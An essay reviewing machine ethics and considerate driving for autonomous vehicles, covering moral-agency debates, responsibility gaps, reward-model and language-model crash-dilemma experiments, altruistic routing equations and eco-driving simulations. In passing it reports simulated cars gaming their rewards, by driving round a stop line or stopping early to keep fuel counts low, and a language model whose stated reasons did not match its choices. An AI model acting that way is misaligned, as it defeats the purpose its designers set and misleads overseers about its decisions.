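### Understanding, reasons and rules

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) identifies a weak point in the chess comparison. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so anyone can tell whether the program plays well. Nobody has an agreed way to score a car that drives off a cliff, killing its one passenger, to save five people in another car. Someone must decide what counts as processing moral information properly before anyone can say that a machine does so.

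A second objection is that a machine could not act for the right reasons, even if it always did what a good person would do. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made this argument in 2015, in a paper mainly about autonomous weapons. For example, a driver who leaves cyclists plenty of room only to avoid scratching his paintwork keeps them as safe as a considerate driver would, but he might take less care around a pedestrian whose soft coat wouldn't scratch the car.

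As the example shows, motives matter to other people partly because they help predict what someone will do in a new situation. The simulated cars in Tartu that drove round the stop line had the same fault as the man with the paintwork, because they had learned to avoid the line and not the danger. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes a remedy in which a learning system works out its obligations from explicit reasons and a separate component keeps its behaviour in line with them. This might make the behaviour more dependable, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks that acting for a reason requires a mind that cares about that reason.

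How much it matters that a car cannot understand its choices probably depends on what the car is doing. Parents at a school have little reason to care why a car takes the main road instead of driving past the school, as long as it keeps doing so. The lack of understanding matters more when a car chooses who dies, because people may find it disrespectful to be killed by the choice of something that cannot grasp what death is.

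Others doubt that anyone could write morality down for a machine. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025), a paper by researchers in law and vehicle engineering at Széchenyi István University in Hungary, argues that human moral decisions are too vague and dependent on context for any formal specification to capture, and that a car programmed with moral commands would apply them blindly. Against such doubts, Moor argues that people manage to act well without an algorithm, and that a robot might have an equivalent of whatever procedure they do use. Formosa and Ryan add that nobody could write down how to play expert Go either, yet programs learned to do it. But Go also has a winner, so van Wynsberghe and Robbins's objection applies here too. Even when a machine learns something nobody can write down, the people teaching it must be able to recognise a good answer.

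### Safe cars or moral cars

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think that engineers should build safe machines and stop calling them moral. Guards on lawnmowers and sensors on lift doors make those machines safer without any ethical reasoning. They argue that something can work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role, such as a therapy dog in a care home or Corti, a program that checks emergency calls for signs of a heart attack while the operator makes the decision. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. They also worry that people who hand moral decisions to machines will get worse at making them.

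Formosa and Ryan answer that safety is not enough when the machine has to choose between one person's safety and another's. Corti has a human operator, but a car in an emergency has no time to consult anyone. Fossa, writing in the collection by Poulsen and colleagues, says society can forbid self-driving cars, build them with no moral sensitivity, or build them to respect moral constraints. He prefers the last, because driving takes moral agency when a human does it. Formosa and Ryan say the worry about losing moral skill applies only if such machines become widespread, but the self-driving car industry aims to make its cars widespread.

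They are right that the word "safe" does not specify how a car should divide the road between a cyclist and its own passenger. But the car need not reason about ethics, because its designers can weigh the two risks beforehand and give it the result. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the same collection, similarly recommends that in crash dilemmas the car establish the facts and then do what the law requires, with no moral reasoning of its own.

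The argument from lack of time also applies only to emergencies. A car chooses its route before it sets off, and a city can decide months ahead whether cars should use the school street. Most social goals concern choices like these, which humans have plenty of time to make.

### The law and the owner's preferences

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni went further in 2017, arguing that cars have no moral agency and little need to be taught ethics. The law already settles many questions, such as whether to stop at a stop sign. For the rest, the car can follow its owner's values, which software might infer from the owner's past choices.

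This approach is attractive because it does not require philosophers to agree and leaves the decisions with people who can defend them. It works well for a choice that affects only the passenger, such as how sharply to accelerate on an empty road.

This approach works less well for the school street. Both routes are legal and the owner wants to save three minutes, so the car goes past the children. Neither the law nor the owner's wishes protect them. Etzioni and Etzioni could reply that the city should close the street at school times, or that the state should tax carbon, so that the law includes the goal. That is often the best solution. But laws usually set limits, and much driving happens within them. If the law requires cars to pass cyclists with at least 1.5 metres to spare, leaving two metres may be safer, but it sometimes means waiting behind the cyclist, and an owner in a hurry will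 want the car to pass at 1.5.

Software that learned a considerate owner's habits would leave a cyclist the extra half metre. The cyclist's safety would then depend on the character of whoever owned the car behind, as it does now, and in a robotaxi the owner is a company. The law may not address emissions, and the owner may have no preference about them. Etzioni and Etzioni's approach removes the need for a car with moral judgement, but somebody still has to decide what the car should do in such cases.

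### Shared agency and the responsibility gap

If a car is not a moral agent, any blame for what it does must fall on people, but some philosophers have argued that it may fall on no one. Robert Sparrow argued this about autonomous weapons. The programmers cannot fully predict what the weapon will do, and the officers' orders do not fully determine it, so he thinks it unfair to blame either. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Philosophers call this absence of anyone to blame a responsibility gap.

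Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin faced a similar difficulty with cars. They would not blame manufacturers, because fear of blame might stop companies from developing a beneficial technology. They would not blame individual users for inattention either, because nobody can be expected to stay alert for something that almost never happens. They proposed instead that all users pay through a tax or compulsory insurance. This would compensate victims but do little to satisfy people's desire to see a culprit punished, a problem John Danaher calls the retribution gap.

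Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks these arguments attribute too much independence to the machine. On his account, a self-driving car has a kind of agency, because it pursues goals using a model of its surroundings, obeys rules, and is supervised by people who can stop it or change its software. He does not consider it a responsible agent, because it cannot understand criticism or defend what it did. He compares it in these respects to a small child. When a parent tells a child to rake leaves and supervises the job, the two are acting together, even if the child does most of the raking. If an adult has the child help rob a bank, the adult is to blame, even if the child carries the gun.

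Nyholm applies this to two crashes from 2016. In the first, a Google test car hit a bus, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. In the second, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on hit a lorry, killing the man in the car. Tesla said that the customer was always in control and responsible. Nyholm can make sense of both positions. If a human is actively supervising the car, as Tesla's account supposed, responsibility belongs mainly with that human. If the maker monitors the car and keeps adjusting how it drives, the maker is the more important partner.

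For other cases he suggests asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences about driving style it follows, who can best observe its behaviour, and who understands roughly how it works. For a robotaxi, the answer to almost all of these questions is the company. For a privately owned car, the answers are split between the owner, who chooses the destination, and the maker, who largely determines how the car gets there. A personal ethics setting would shift some responsibility to the owner, because the car would then also follow the owner's preferences about risk.

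de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that the gap remains when many people are involved without any obvious collaboration among them. Suppose a supplier trained the camera software on too few pictures of cyclists at night, the carmaker set a narrow passing distance, and the owner put off an update. None of them worked with the others on the manoeuvre that injured someone. Nyholm accepts that it can be very hard to say which human is most responsible. But this is a different problem from Sparrow's. There are too many candidates here, where Sparrow found none, and courts have long experience of dividing liability among several parties.

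People may never ask who is to blame for everyday harms, such as the extra exhaust from a fleet of cars, because these don't leave a victim who will want an explanation, as a crash does. However, a weight that someone typed into a car's objective function is easier to trace than a human driver's habits. This advantage is smaller when the car learns its priorities in training.

### Learning ethics from two raters

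In *The Ethical Decision Head* (August 2026), Mbrice, Ali and colleagues at Stony Brook University described a program that was meant to learn crash decisions from human reactions. They designed it to take over when braking can't prevent a collision and to choose between going straight, swerving left and swerving right. They wrote 200 scenarios and turned each into a list of 40 numbers, including the number of pedestrians in each of the three paths. They trained the program on 160 scenarios and tested it on the other 40. Under their utilitarian rule, the correct choice was the path with the fewest pedestrian casualties. That path was on the left in 100 scenarios, straight ahead in 60 and on the right in 40.

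Two people from a college population, neither with any training in ethical theory, looked at pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical. A second network, the reward model, then learned to give each option a score *R* that would predict their choices:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*_A − *R*_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of preferring A, and a one-point lead for A raises it to about 73%. This learned score made up 70% of the reward used to train the driving program, and fixed safety terms the rest.

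The program agreed with the utilitarian rule in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). It never swerved left, although always swerving left would have matched the rule in half of the full set of scenarios. When the researchers removed the raters and trained the program on a reward they wrote themselves, agreement peaked at 90.3%. They also trained a "Kantian" version, for which the right answer was always to go straight. It learned to do so, but this showed only that the training software worked.

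Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters favoured self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most lives, and that the program faithfully learned "human ethics as humans practice it". Elsewhere they attribute the poor result to overfitting, meaning that the reward model learned accidental quirks of its few examples. Overfitting seems more likely. People who admire self-sacrifice have no reason to approve of swerving right but never left, unless the two paths differed systematically. The correct answers also counted only pedestrians, so a car that sacrificed its passenger to spare more pedestrians should have scored well.

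The 90.3% is not much of an achievement in ethics either, because the program received the three pedestrian counts as input, and picking the smallest takes one line of code. The researchers acknowledge that an experiment with two raters can't show what people in general prefer.

### What language models chose in 13,122 dilemmas

Some experimental driving systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to interpret a scene and choose what to do. To study the moral choices of such models, Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025), in *Where is morality on wheels?*, told five of them that they were controlling a car whose brakes had failed. The car could hit a barrier and endanger its passengers, or keep going and endanger pedestrians.

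The passenger and pedestrian groups each had two, four or six people. The researchers also varied the share of each group who were young (aged 5 to 29), the share who were female, and the risk of death, which was 20, 40 or 60% for passengers and 40, 60 or 80% for pedestrians. These eight factors had three values each, and the pedestrians were crossing either legally or illegally, so there were 3⁸ × 2 = 13,122 combinations. Every model answered all of them.

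GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large spared the pedestrians every time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo nearly every time. Xu and colleagues describe the general tendency as minimising overall harm, but the results don't support that description. In 3,078 of the scenarios, about 23%, expected deaths (group size multiplied by risk) were higher among the passengers than among the pedestrians. In the most extreme of these, two of the models sacrificed six passengers with a 60% risk each (3.6 expected deaths) to spare two pedestrians with a 40% risk each (0.8). Always protecting pedestrians is a different rule from minimising harm, though one can defend it with an argument like Berkey's about who creates the danger.

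Only GPT-4's answers varied enough for the researchers to estimate what influenced them. It chose to save passengers more often when they were at greater risk, young, or female. Under the researchers' fitted equation, GPT-4 would save the six passengers just described over the two pedestrians about 96% of the time if the passengers were all young women, and about 48% of the time if they were all older men. This assumes the pedestrians are older men whose way of crossing counts against them. Few governments would knowingly approve a car that weighed passengers' lives by age and sex.

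It is unclear whether crossing legally or illegally counted against a pedestrian. The paper says in one place that jaywalking did, but in another that GPT-4 saved the passengers when the pedestrians were obeying the law, which would be a bizarre preference and may be a labelling mistake. The researchers also reworded their instructions until the answers became stable, so some of the consistency may come from the wording. All five models date from 2023 or 2024 and have been replaced by newer ones, so their specific preferences are mainly of historical interest.

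### Judgement or prediction

Both experiments could have gone better. With a thousand careful raters or a newer language model, a car might match people's moral opinions almost perfectly. It still wouldn't be obvious that the car was making moral judgements, since a program can predict how a jury will vote without being a juror. If people's opinions were biased, an accurate predictor would reproduce the kind of bias that Himmelreich warned designers not to copy, and it would still count as successful because its predictions matched those opinions.

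Another question is which opinions to match. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) reports an objection by the philosopher John Harris, who thinks society should settle matters of life and death by slow legal and moral deliberation, not by gut reactions to cartoon-like vignettes. This objection applies to raters who click on the more ethical of two swerves, because they are giving gut reactions.

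Moor proposed a better test than agreement, which was to ask the machine to justify its decisions and see whether the justifications persuade. But language models can now produce fluent justifications that don't describe how they reach their decisions. Mistral Large tended to cite minimising harm while making the same choice whatever the harm was, so its explanation, even if persuasive, did not describe what produced the decisions. A stricter test would change the facts the explanation mentions and check whether the decision changes with them.

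People would sometimes fail that test too. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves cite psychological research suggesting that irrelevant details of a situation affect human moral judgement, and children first learn right from wrong largely from other people's approval. So learning from examples cannot by itself disqualify a machine. But adults can take in a criticism and either answer it or behave differently afterwards, as Nyholm demanded of a responsible agent. A car with a language model could certainly hold the conversation, but a test would need to check whether it then drove differently past the school. Neither experiment tried anything like this, or tested ordinary driving at all.

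### Designing for either answer

If the sceptics are right, every priority in the car is somebody's decision, and designers should treat it as one. Nobody would advertise the car as ethical, and the company would record who chose each weight, why, and on whose authority. It would do the same for training data, because recruiting two students as raters is also a decision about values. Engineers would look for situations in which the software earns its reward but defeats the purpose, as the Tartu cars did. Very important goals would be safer as fixed limits than as something the car might not learn from examples.

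If the sceptics are wrong, a car could do some things that fixed rules do badly. It might recognise that it is sensible to cross a double yellow line to give a wobbling cyclist more room, but not to save ten seconds. Adam Poulsen, the collection's lead author, would still let machines make ethical decisions only in limited situations that people have defined beforehand, with built-in safety measures always taking priority. Winfield would want public consultation before anyone used such machines, and stricter oversight than for ordinary robots.

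Even then, being good at moral decisions would not entitle the car to make them. Moor gives the example of a robot that knows exactly what someone ought to have for dinner. That person may still prefer to choose for herself, and a town's residents may likewise prefer to make the decisions about their own streets.

A car that reached Moor's fourth grade would be conscious and have free will. Formosa and Ryan think such a machine would deserve rights similar to a human's. Its objective function would then have to include its own survival as well as the passenger's and the pedestrian's.

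## Mathematical models of cars that choose routes for everyone's benefit

A car can choose a route that helps other people without making a moral judgement, as long as it can estimate how much it will delay them. Economists had a formula for this by the 1950s. Researchers have since used it to model what would happen if some cars chose routes to cut everyone's total travel time while other drivers kept choosing the quickest route for themselves. In these models, the altruistic cars often help, mainly benefiting people in other cars, but they sometimes change nothing and occasionally make traffic worse.

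### The delay one car causes

Traffic is in user equilibrium when no driver can save time by changing route alone. Drivers who know the travel times tend to reach this pattern because some switch to a quicker route until it is no longer quicker. The social optimum is the pattern that minimizes all drivers' total travel time. The two can differ because a driver who joins a busy road slows the other cars on it but has no reason to consider their delay.

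The marginal social cost of a road is the total time that one more car on it costs everybody. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, write it as:

t(f) + f × t′(f)

Here *f* is the number of cars using the road, t(f) is how long the trip takes with that many cars, and t′(f) is how much one more car lengthens each trip. The marginal social cost of one more car is the time its own trip takes plus the total delay it causes the other cars. Suppose 1,000 cars are using a road that takes 20 minutes, and one more car would add 0.01 minutes to each of their trips. The marginal social cost is 20 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 30 minutes.

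A selfish driver considers only the 20 minutes, while an altruistic vehicle considers all 30 and so would choose an empty road that takes 25. It behaves like a selfish driver who pays a toll equal to the second part of the formula, which is 10 minutes here, or $3 at the $0.30 a minute used earlier for the school street. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) explains that charging every driver this toll produces the social optimum on any network, provided that all drivers value time equally. Making every car altruistic would do the same, but difficulties arise when only some cars are altruistic.

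### Two roads and an uneven bargain

In a standard example, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, traffic divides between two roads. The first always takes one hour. The second takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the traffic uses it, so it takes half an hour with half the traffic and an hour with all of it.

Selfish drivers all take the second road, because it never takes longer than the first, and their trips average one hour. The social optimum is an even split, in which half the drivers take an hour and half take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes.

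The second road's marginal social cost is *x* + *x* × 1, or 2*x*. An altruistic car therefore takes the first road whenever more than half the traffic is on the second. If a share *a* of cars is altruistic, and *a* is at most one half, they all take the first road and everyone else takes the second. The average time is then *a* + (1 − *a*)².

| Share of altruistic cars | Hours for their passengers | Hours for human drivers | Average |
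|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The human drivers get the whole benefit. The altruistic cars' passengers still take an hour, as they would if nobody were altruistic. When 10% of cars are altruistic, any one of their passengers could save six minutes by switching the altruism off, but this would add a total of 54 minutes to the journeys of the cars already on the second road. At 50%, switching off would save the passenger 30 minutes, so the temptation to free-ride grows as the scheme succeeds. In this respect, routes are harder to manage than Johanna's crash settings, where the selfish choice was worth the same to her whatever other people did.

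If drivers valued half an hour at $9, a $9 toll on the second road would make selfish drivers split evenly between the two roads. If the authority shared the revenue equally, everyone would get back $4.50, worth 15 minutes. Drivers on the second road would travel for 30 minutes and pay a net $4.50, while drivers on the first would travel for 60 minutes and receive $4.50. Both groups would be as well off as if they had made a free 45-minute trip.

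A robotaxi company could instead offer passengers a discount for taking the slower road. At 10%, $1.80 would compensate a passenger for the six minutes, and other people would save time worth about $16. But most of those people are not the company's customers, so it has little reason to pay for the discount unless a city contributes.

### Larger networks

Yi and Wei (May 2026) extend the analysis to networks of any shape. In their model, a fixed amount of traffic travels from one place to another. Human drivers minimise their own travel time, and autonomous cars minimise the total travel time. The time on each road is *kf*ⁿ + *b*, where *f* is the traffic on the road, *b* is the time when the road is empty, *k* is how sensitive the time is to traffic, and *n* is the same for all roads. A widely used planning formula from the United States Bureau of Public Roads has this form, usually with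 *n* set to 4, so doubling the traffic multiplies the congestion delay by 16.

With these travel times, Yi and Wei prove that the number of cars on each road is the same in every equilibrium, and so is the total travel time. The mix of altruistic and other cars on each road may still vary. For example, two identical roads each carry half the traffic, but either could carry most of the altruistic cars. Without this result, a claim that altruistic cars cut travel time might be true of one equilibrium and false of another.

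They then give conditions for each possible effect. Altruistic cars cannot increase total travel time if no route ends up with more human drivers than before, because the altruistic cars have then replaced human drivers without pushing any onto other routes. This is always possible where the roads run side by side between the same two junctions, as in Pigou's example, or where several such groups of roads follow one another.

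Altruistic cars change nothing if every route takes the same time when empty. The routes then differ only in congestion delay, which the altruistic formula multiplies by the same number on every route, so altruistic and selfish cars rank the routes the same way. Pigou's roads are at the other extreme because one takes an hour when empty and the other takes no time.

### When the first altruists change nothing

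A small change to Pigou's example shows another way for altruism to have no effect. Suppose the first road takes 0.8 hours instead of one. Selfish drivers now put 80% of the traffic on the second road and 20% on the first, and everyone takes 0.8 hours. If 10% of cars become altruistic and take the first road, selfish drivers shift to the second road until the split is the same as before, so nobody's travel time changes. Altruistic cars reduce total travel time only once they exceed the 20% of traffic that would have used the first road anyway, and the total is lowest when they make up 60%.

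Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, found the same pattern at a motorway weaving section, where an off-ramp soon follows an on-ramp, so cars joining must cross the paths of cars leaving. Cars continuing along the motorway in the outer lane can stay among the crossing cars or move to the inner lane. In the cases they analyse, selfish drivers move to the inner lane too often, so altruistic cars help by staying in the outer lane.

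In Wang and colleagues' main example, the altruistic cars had no effect on total delay until they made up about 60% of the through traffic in the outer lane. Delay then fell to its minimum at about 70% and stayed there. Below 60%, whenever an altruistic car stayed in the outer lane, a human driver moved out of it, so the number in each lane stayed the same. Wang and colleagues describe this as human drivers exploiting the altruists. In another example, which mixed cars and drivers with several degrees of altruism, total delay did not start to fall until about 75%.

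Wang and colleagues based the 60% figure on delay formulas fitted to 415 runs of a traffic simulator, so it is not a forecast for real motorways. They say the formulas suit freely flowing traffic better than queues. The explanation for the threshold applies more generally. Altruistic cars start to help when they outnumber the drivers who would have made the considerate choice for selfish reasons. Pigou's original example had no such drivers, so even the first altruistic car helped.

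Where traffic improves only once most cars choose routes for everyone's benefit, it is harder to justify asking the first owners of automated cars to accept longer trips, because those trips would achieve nothing until most other cars did the same. A city would do better to start with routes that selfish drivers avoid completely.

### When altruistic cars make traffic worse

An altruistic car estimates the effect of its route choice by assuming that everyone else will keep to their current routes. Others may switch routes in response, which can undo the benefit.

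Brown and Marden give an example with 2,000 cars (in rounded-up units) and two main routes. Each route has one road that always takes an hour and one that takes an hour for every 1,000 cars on it. A link that takes no time joins the routes halfway, so a driver can take both of the roads that slow with traffic. A separate road always takes three hours. If everyone is selfish, 1,000 cars take each main route and every trip takes two hours, for a total of 4,000 hours.

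If half the drivers respond to marginal-cost tolls, which has the same effect as making their cars altruistic, they take the three-hour road. The other 1,000 drivers use the link and drive on both congestible roads, so each of those roads still carries 1,000 cars and the trip still takes two hours. Total travel time rises to 5,000 hours, because each altruist's trip takes an hour longer and nobody's trip is shorter. With these round numbers, the altruists would be indifferent between the three-hour road and the main routes, but Brown and Marden adjust the figures in their proof so that the altruists strictly prefer the three-hour road.

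Yi and Wei give a test for whether a few altruistic cars will cause this problem on a given network where travel times rise linearly with traffic. The test compares the extra time the altruistic cars spend with the time other people save after changing their routes. They apply it to a similar network with a direct road that takes 18.3 units of time (treated here as minutes) when empty.

In their model, everyone's trip takes about 13.9 minutes when there are no altruistic cars. An altruistic car that moved to the direct road would take 4.41 minutes longer, and its formula predicts that other people would save a total of 4.89 minutes. But some human drivers then switch to the link, which takes them over the two most congested roads, so the actual saving is only 4.38 minutes. Total travel time therefore rises slightly, and keeps rising until about 5% of the cars are altruistic. Even then, the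 increase is less than 0.1%, compared with 25% in Brown and Marden's example.

The theoretical worst case is more serious. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. If delay rises linearly with traffic and half the cars are altruistic, total travel time can be up to 1.5 times what it would be if all the cars were selfish. Entirely selfish traffic takes at most 4/3 as long as the optimum, the ratio in Pigou's example. The 1.5 limit falls as the mix becomes less even, to 1.1 when 10% of cars are altruistic. Brown allows altruistic and selfish cars to have different roads open to them, as they would if a robotaxi company kept its cars off certain streets.

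*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) shows that this difference in access matters. On the same kind of network, adding altruistic cars never increases total travel time if all cars can use every route. Most cities cannot rely on this guarantee, because a street that links two parallel routes halfway along, as in the examples above, violates its conditions.

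Brown and Marden study tolls that depend only on conditions on the road being tolled, when drivers differ in how much they care about tolls. They prove that any such toll that improves the worst case across all networks must make traffic worse on at least one network. The altruistic formula has the same limitation, since it uses only each road's own traffic and travel time.

The proof does not cover planners who know the map, and Brown and Marden point out that many planners would know it. If a company could predict how human drivers would respond, it could avoid doing harm by sending its cars along the routes selfish drivers would have taken whenever it found nothing better. One dispatcher for the whole fleet is not enough. Yi and Wei show that if the dispatcher treats human drivers' routes as fixed, the result is the same as when the cars decide separately, as long as each extra car on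 a road adds at least as much delay as the one before.

### Passengers who accept a slightly longer trip

Few passengers would accept an unlimited delay for the benefit of strangers. *Altruistic Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2018) assumes that each passenger will accept a route that takes up to some multiple of the quickest available travel time, perhaps in exchange for a cheaper ride. Its example is a Friday afternoon in Los Angeles with three routes to the San Fernando Valley. In free-flowing traffic, Coldwater Canyon takes 25 minutes, the 405 freeway takes 30 and Laurel Canyon takes 35. Selfish drivers use Laurel Canyon only when congestion has made the other two routes take at least 35 minutes. If passengers in automated cars accept a trip 20% longer than the quickest, a planner can send some of them on the 405 at 30 minutes and keep Coldwater Canyon flowing at 25.

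Small concessions can have large effects in Bıyık and colleagues' model because it includes traffic jams. In the earlier formulas, a crowded road gets slower but can always take more cars. In this model, too many cars cause a jam, and fewer get through than before the jam formed.

Suppose three roads take 25, 26 and 60 minutes when they flow freely. The first has just enough room for the human drivers, and the second has just enough for the automated cars. If the automated cars' passengers accept one extra minute, everyone arrives within 26 minutes. If they are selfish, some move to the first road and jam it, which reduces the number of cars it can carry. The displaced cars then jam the second road too, and the overflow has to use the third. The jams grow until every road takes 60 minutes. Since the third road could be any length, Bıyık and colleagues conclude that even a tiny amount of altruism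 can bring an unlimited improvement.

That describes the most favourable case. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulation of four parallel roads, where three quarters of the cars were automated, moving from a badly congested equilibrium to the best selfish one cut total delay by two thirds without any altruism. Altruism added much less. When passengers accepted trips up to 25% longer, the remaining delay fell by 14%, and accepting trips up to 50% longer raised that reduction only to 16%. Bıyık and colleagues leave open how a planner would move real traffic from one equilibrium to another.

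### Setting how much other people count

Choosing a route is only one way to be considerate. A car also decides whether to let someone merge and how smoothly to drive in front of another vehicle. For these choices, researchers often borrow a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which expresses a person's concern for others as an angle φ:

value of an action = cos φ × own benefit + sin φ × other people's benefit

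At an angle of 0°, the car counts only its own benefit. At 45° it counts its own and other people's equally, and at 90° it counts only other people's. Suppose opening a gap delays the car's passengers by two seconds and saves a merging driver five. At 15° the weighted loss is 1.9 and the weighted gain is 1.3, so the car keeps going. At 30° the figures are 1.7 and 2.5, so it makes room. The loss and gain are equal at about 22°. The angle serves much the same purpose as Contissa and colleagues' ethical knob, but for everyday driving.

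In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained simulated cars to deal with a vehicle merging onto a busy motorway. They varied the angle that sets how much weight a car gives to others relative to itself, and an angle between the two extremes worked best. They also separated concern for human drivers from concern for other automated cars. When the cars gave weight only to themselves and each other, a human driver trying to merge failed in most of the tests. The failure rate was 12.2% when the cars also gave weight to human drivers, but 74.4% when only one car did so.

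The last comparison is weaker than it looks because Toghi and colleagues designed the scene so that no car could create a safe gap alone. They also gave the cars by far their largest reward for a successful merge, so they trained the cars directly for the result that the tests measured. Their simulated human drivers followed a fairly cautious model. The researchers expect their method to work with other models of human driving, but they leave testing this to later work.

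The angle can also govern how a car drives when another vehicle is behind it. *Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving* (Wang, 2024) scores an automated car on how gently it accelerates and brakes, which saves fuel, and combines this with a score for the vehicle immediately behind. The combined score leaves out everyone else, so even at 90° the car would ignore a cyclist beside it or the tenth vehicle in the queue.

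An angle therefore means little until the designers say whose benefit it covers. In the formula above, a car at 90° would delay its own passengers by ten minutes to save a stranger one second. Wang, He and Li use the same angle for their motorway lanes, but they replace other people's benefit with the total for everyone, including the car's own passengers, so their car at 90° would not cause that delay. A law that required a particular angle would also have to define both terms of the formula.

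### What the equations leave out

Proofs about equilibrium apply to settled traffic, in which drivers know how long each route takes and have had time to adjust. But an accident or a football match can change the best route within minutes. Most of these models also keep the number of trips fixed. If altruistic cars made the second road in Pigou's example quicker, some train passengers might start driving on it, and some of the time saved would be lost.

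An altruistic car must also know how much one more vehicle will slow each road, which is harder to measure than the current travel time. *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions* (2021) allows for errors in the delay estimates that altruistic cars use and calculates the degree of altruism that minimizes the worst possible delay. Only trials can show how large these errors are on a real road and whether drivers respond as the equations predict.

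The most important omission, for a city, is in the definition of the social optimum, which counts only the travel time of people in vehicles. It leaves out residents who breathe the exhaust and children crossing the road. Suppose the main road in the earlier example is congested and the street past the school is three minutes quicker. Taking that street would save time for a car's passenger and for people still on the main road, so minimising total travel time favours driving past the school. To keep cars away, somebody would have to add the children's safety to the formula or close the street to through traffic.

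## Simulations of cars that weigh emissions and other people's risk

Simulations can include some effects that the routing equations leave out, such as exhaust and danger to cyclists. A traffic simulator moves each vehicle separately and calculates the fuel it burns as it speeds up, slows down or waits. Researchers can then change how some of the cars drive and rerun the same rush hour.

### Arriving on green

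Cars in towns waste a lot of fuel by stopping at red lights, idling and accelerating again. Eco-driving means adjusting a car's speed to avoid this. The car needs data on when the light will change, which the traffic light can send by radio.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and is 200 metres from a red light that will turn green in 20 seconds. A driver who keeps to that speed reaches the light after about 14 seconds, then stops and waits. An eco-driving car slows to 36 km/h and arrives just as the light changes. It crosses the line no later than the other driver would, and because it is still moving, it needs only about half as much energy as the stopped car to get back to 50 km/h. If other cars are already waiting at the light, it times its arrival for when the queue will have cleared.

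Drivers behind the car in the same lane have to slow down too, so they also tend to reach the light after it has changed, and they save fuel without any special equipment. The passenger in this example gives up nothing for the cleaner air, which makes eco-driving much easier to justify than a three-minute detour.

Training software to do this is difficult because cars can earn rewards in unintended ways. In *Learning Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections*, Jayawardana and Wu (2022) trained cars by trial and error at a single simulated crossroads, rewarding low fuel use and high speed. A car could score well on fuel by stopping at the start of the approach road, because this kept other vehicles out of the area where the software counted fuel. The researchers added a large penalty to prevent this. The simulated cars in Tartu exploited a similar loophole by driving round the stop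 line. When every car was automated, carbon dioxide emissions fell by up to 25% and average speed rose by 20%. When a quarter of the cars were automated, the cut in emissions was at least half as large.

### A million scenarios in three cities

Earlier studies of eco-driving reported savings ranging from 2 to 56%, and most covered only a few junctions. Wu's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology therefore simulated more than 6,000 junctions with traffic lights in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco for *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024). They identified 33 factors that affect the savings, such as the weather, the slope of the road and the age of the vehicles, and chose about a million representative combinations.

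Training separate software for each combination would have taken too long, so the researchers sorted the junctions into 28 groups by number of lanes, number of signal phases and share of eco-driving cars. They trained two versions for each group. Training rewarded both versions for speed and penalized them for emissions and for standing still, but one version's penalty for standing still had 3.5 times the weight of the other's. The software controlled only acceleration and braking, so a car with driver assistance could use it too.

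For each scenario, the researchers picked the version with the lowest emissions among those that passed three tests. At least as many cars had to get through the junction as with human drivers, the next junction had to have room for any extra cars, and the average wait at the previous junction could not increase. If no version passed, the researchers assumed ordinary driving and counted no emissions saving.

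When every car was eco-driving, carbon dioxide emissions at the junctions fell by 11 to 22%, depending on the city. They fell more in Atlanta than in San Francisco, probably because Atlanta's higher speed limits and longer approach roads give cars more room to adjust. When only 10% of cars were eco-driving, the cities still got 25 to 50% of the full benefit, because each of those cars also smoothed the traffic behind it. But at the motorway weaving section that Wang and colleagues studied, altruistic cars had no benefit until they made up most of the through traffic in their lane. A city that wants early results from a small number of automated cars should therefore probably start with eco-driving at traffic lights.

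About 70% of the benefit came from 20% of the junctions, so a city could begin by installing transmitters at those. But most of the best junctions at 10% adoption were no longer the best at higher levels. For example, a long green phase went with smaller savings when few cars were eco-driving but larger savings when all were. A city that chose its junctions while few cars were eco-driving might have to move the transmitters later.

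The effect on passengers' time is less certain. The researchers had decided in advance to reject any software that reduced the number of cars getting through, so they found how much carbon eco-driving could save without such a reduction. That number also doesn't show how long each trip takes, since a junction can pass 900 cars an hour whether each one takes 30 seconds to approach it or 40. Large delays seem unlikely, because the software earned rewards for speed and traffic at Jayawardana and Wu's single crossroads became faster.

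Jayawardana and colleagues estimate that the full saving would be 1.3 to 2.7% of all United States emissions. This is probably too high, because they count every mile driven on the country's main and connecting roads, including rural ones, as driving at a junction with traffic lights.

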